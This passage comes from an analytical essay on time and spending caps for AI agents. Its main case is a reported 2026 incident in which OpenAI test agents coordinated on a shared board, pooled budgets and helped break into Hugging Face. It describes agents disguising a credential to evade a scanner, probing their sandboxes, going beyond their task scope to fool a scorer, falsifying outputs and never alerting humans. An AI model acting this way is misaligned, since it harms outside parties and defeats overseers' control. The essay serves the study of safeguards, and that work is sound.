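A limit of half an hour would have ended that attempt. Whether shorter runs help in general depends on how the agent searches. If it tries things at random, six ten-minute runs give it the same chance of success as one hour-long run. If it has to work something out over the whole hour, ten-minute runs may never succeed, unless one run can leave notes for the next.

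In another of OpenAI's cases, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its use of a login credential, it disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and told the user why. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a limit on single actions would be poorly suited to catching the plan.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI gives no counts, but it judged the missed actions to be of low severity. One missed command would have tried to shut down every process the model could stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, so its low severity seems to have depended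 partly on luck.

### When a limit on each agent doesn't limit the group

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a test of their ability to attack software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each supposedly isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

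About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared service. Over several days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Each agent had its own budget, but the work could move between them. The agent that started the main message board handed its findings to another agent with the same task and far more budget left. That second agent then directed hundreds of others. Agents near the end of their budgets agreed to risky experiments because they had little left to lose. Some arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended. If each of the 1,200 agents had a budget of $100 (an invented figure), the group could spend $120,000 wherever it was most useful.

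A shared budget solves this problem when one agent starts several others, because the harness has a record of which agents belong together. In this case, the agents formed a group that no operator had planned, so only a limit on the whole evaluation would have covered them all.

Running time did matter. In its technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the board. Many of them were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved. The test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A tighter limit on these tasks would have sacrificed little, because the extra time wasn't producing solutions. But OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and had given some of them far larger allowances than its customers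 get.

Shorter runs also protect less when there are many agents. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance per hour of finding a way to contact the others, about two out of 20,000 will find one in the first hour. Only one agent needs to succeed if it leaves a message where the rest can see it.

Ending many runs at once seems to have worked better. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't expected to run out of budget then. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, though the investigators also attribute the drop to a lack of useful results. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

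Even then, the messages remained after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. A later set of agents found the board and copied a method from it for proving who had written a message. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the shared service. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours.

According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the activity was being trained while an earlier board existed, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels. Clearing an agent's notes or restarting it doesn't remove a habit it learned in training, so no limit on a run can stop that habit from carrying over to the next.

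### A stop that nobody used

People also had chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents got out again through a weakness nobody had known about.

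Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to discover the break-in. In the earlier example, shutting a system down at its first detected attempt kept its chance of success at about 0.1%, but that figure assumes somebody acts on the detection.

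OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully robust and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Its tests of two safeguards that had not been in place support this. Using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. The automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

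### Strategic or merely persistent?

Much of the evidence suggests that the agents were pursuing their assigned task and wouldn't stop. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also reported no malicious intent. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as looking for information about the program that would score their answers.

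The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the record of the agents' work. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But they believed the scorer would read that record and reject answers they had obtained improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer.

Yet the agents understood their limits and worked to get past them. They often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They considered one another's remaining budgets when dividing up the work. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, so persistence at their own tasks doesn't fully explain their behavior.

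These agents meet the usual definition of a strategic system, even though their aims were narrow. Their evasion seemed short-sighted. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get past whichever automatic check blocked the next step, but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. A system can therefore plan its way around a cap even if its only aim is a good score, and that planning matters more to an operator choosing safeguards than how ambitious the system's aims are.

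This picture calls for caution, partly because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse their material. They had six days on site and more material than they could read. The model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records they examined contained outputs that the agents had falsified, in what appear to have all been small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless they cover different attempts or logs.

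None of the agents alerted a human. An automated search of the records found that between three and six considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would report is about one in 170,000. But roughly 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and they were reading one another's messages. Many copies of a model provide far fewer independent chances for an objection than their number suggests.

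The incident also changes what counts as a harmless accident. Setting an impossible task is an ordinary mistake for test writers to make. A weaker model would fail the task and waste some money, and a budget would limit the waste. A more capable and persistent model responded to the same mistake by looking for another way to complete the task. As models improve, they may make fewer accidental errors, but caps could stop containing some of the failures that remain.

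It is unclear how quickly this will happen. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. That combination is probably rare today, but companies want longer runs and more agents working together, and badly specified tasks are common.

### Do caps give false assurance?

Caps are worth having partly because they take little effort to set up. A $500 budget would have saved the company with the looping accounting agent about $49,500, which makes it worth setting even if a strategic system might evade it. The same budget also limits what a strategic system can spend through the capped account.

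Critics worry that having a cap will lead people to give an agent more dangerous work and put off building a better safeguard. OpenAI ran its July tests without its usual protections because it believed the environment was isolated. Anthropic had made the same assumption in its misconfigured evaluations.

Isolation can provide no net benefit if people who trust it remove other protections. Suppose isolation stops 99% of attempts to attack outside systems, but the removed protections had made such attempts a hundred times rarer. Then as many attacks get out as would have with those protections and no isolation.

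These cases don't show that a cap usually displaces something better. Both companies had deliberately removed protections to see what their models could do. A business that puts a spending limit on its invoice agent has no similar reason to turn off its other controls. I can only guess at the effect on ordinary businesses, but I expect it to depend on how they think of the cap. A time limit that someone adds in an afternoon probably displaces very little, but if a business cites that limit in a safety review as its reason for not monitoring an agent, the limit has displaced the monitoring.

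People also disagree about how soon strategic systems will matter. In an interview published in June 2026, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that current training makes long-range scheming unlikely. Developers reward models for results on tasks that he said last a week at most. He thinks the natural prediction is that models learn to grab short-term reward rather than pursue ambitious goals over years. If he is right, when agents evade limits, they will mostly do so to finish the current task, and an operator has less reason to fear an agent that behaves well for months while waiting for an opportunity.

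One reply is that training tasks may be getting longer. In July, OpenAI described models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains them on tasks that long, because a model can work for longer than any of its training tasks lasted.

The Hugging Face incident fits Shah's prediction fairly well, since the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. The consequences are less reassuring, because a few days of reward-seeking was enough for hundreds of agents to break into another company. The simplest version of the argument, in which each run seeks only its own reward, also does not easily explain the agents that sacrificed their own runs, although several of them had concluded that they would fail anyway.

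### Where official guidance puts caps

Singapore has some of the most detailed government guidance on limiting agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January, advises organisations to limit three things:

- the tools and systems an agent can reach, which should be the minimum its task requires
- its autonomy, for example by giving it a fixed procedure to follow
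- the area it can affect, for example by running risky work in a closed environment with little network access

That list contains no limit on running time or total spending, though IMDA does suggest that users could require approval for purchases above a chosen amount and that organisations should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The emphasis on scope makes sense because the failures that concern IMDA most, such as leaked data and unauthorised actions, may take only a moment. But it leaves a gap in protection against runaway loops, for which a budget is the obvious remedy.

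IMDA treats these limits as a first layer. It also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, regular audits of whether that approval still works, testing before release, and automatic monitoring that raises an alert, for instance when an agent repeatedly fails to call a tool. It warns that some risk always remains after limits are set, and asks the organisation to judge whether it can accept that risk. This is a sensible answer to the worry about false assurance, because the organisation has to think about what the cap doesn't cover. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

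Elsewhere, the rules mostly address the companies that build the models. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update by Bengio et al. (2025), found that the few existing governance frameworks for general-purpose AI focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. The European Union's code of practice for such models covers evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. These duties could reveal a failure like the one at Hugging Face sooner, but they do little to help a company decide how long its invoice agent should run.

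An organisation that follows IMDA's advice would have monitoring, alerts and a way to take an agent offline. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and could have ended the run, but its staff decided that stopping wasn't necessary. An operator can make that mistake less likely by deciding in advance which alerts end a run automatically and who has to approve a restart.
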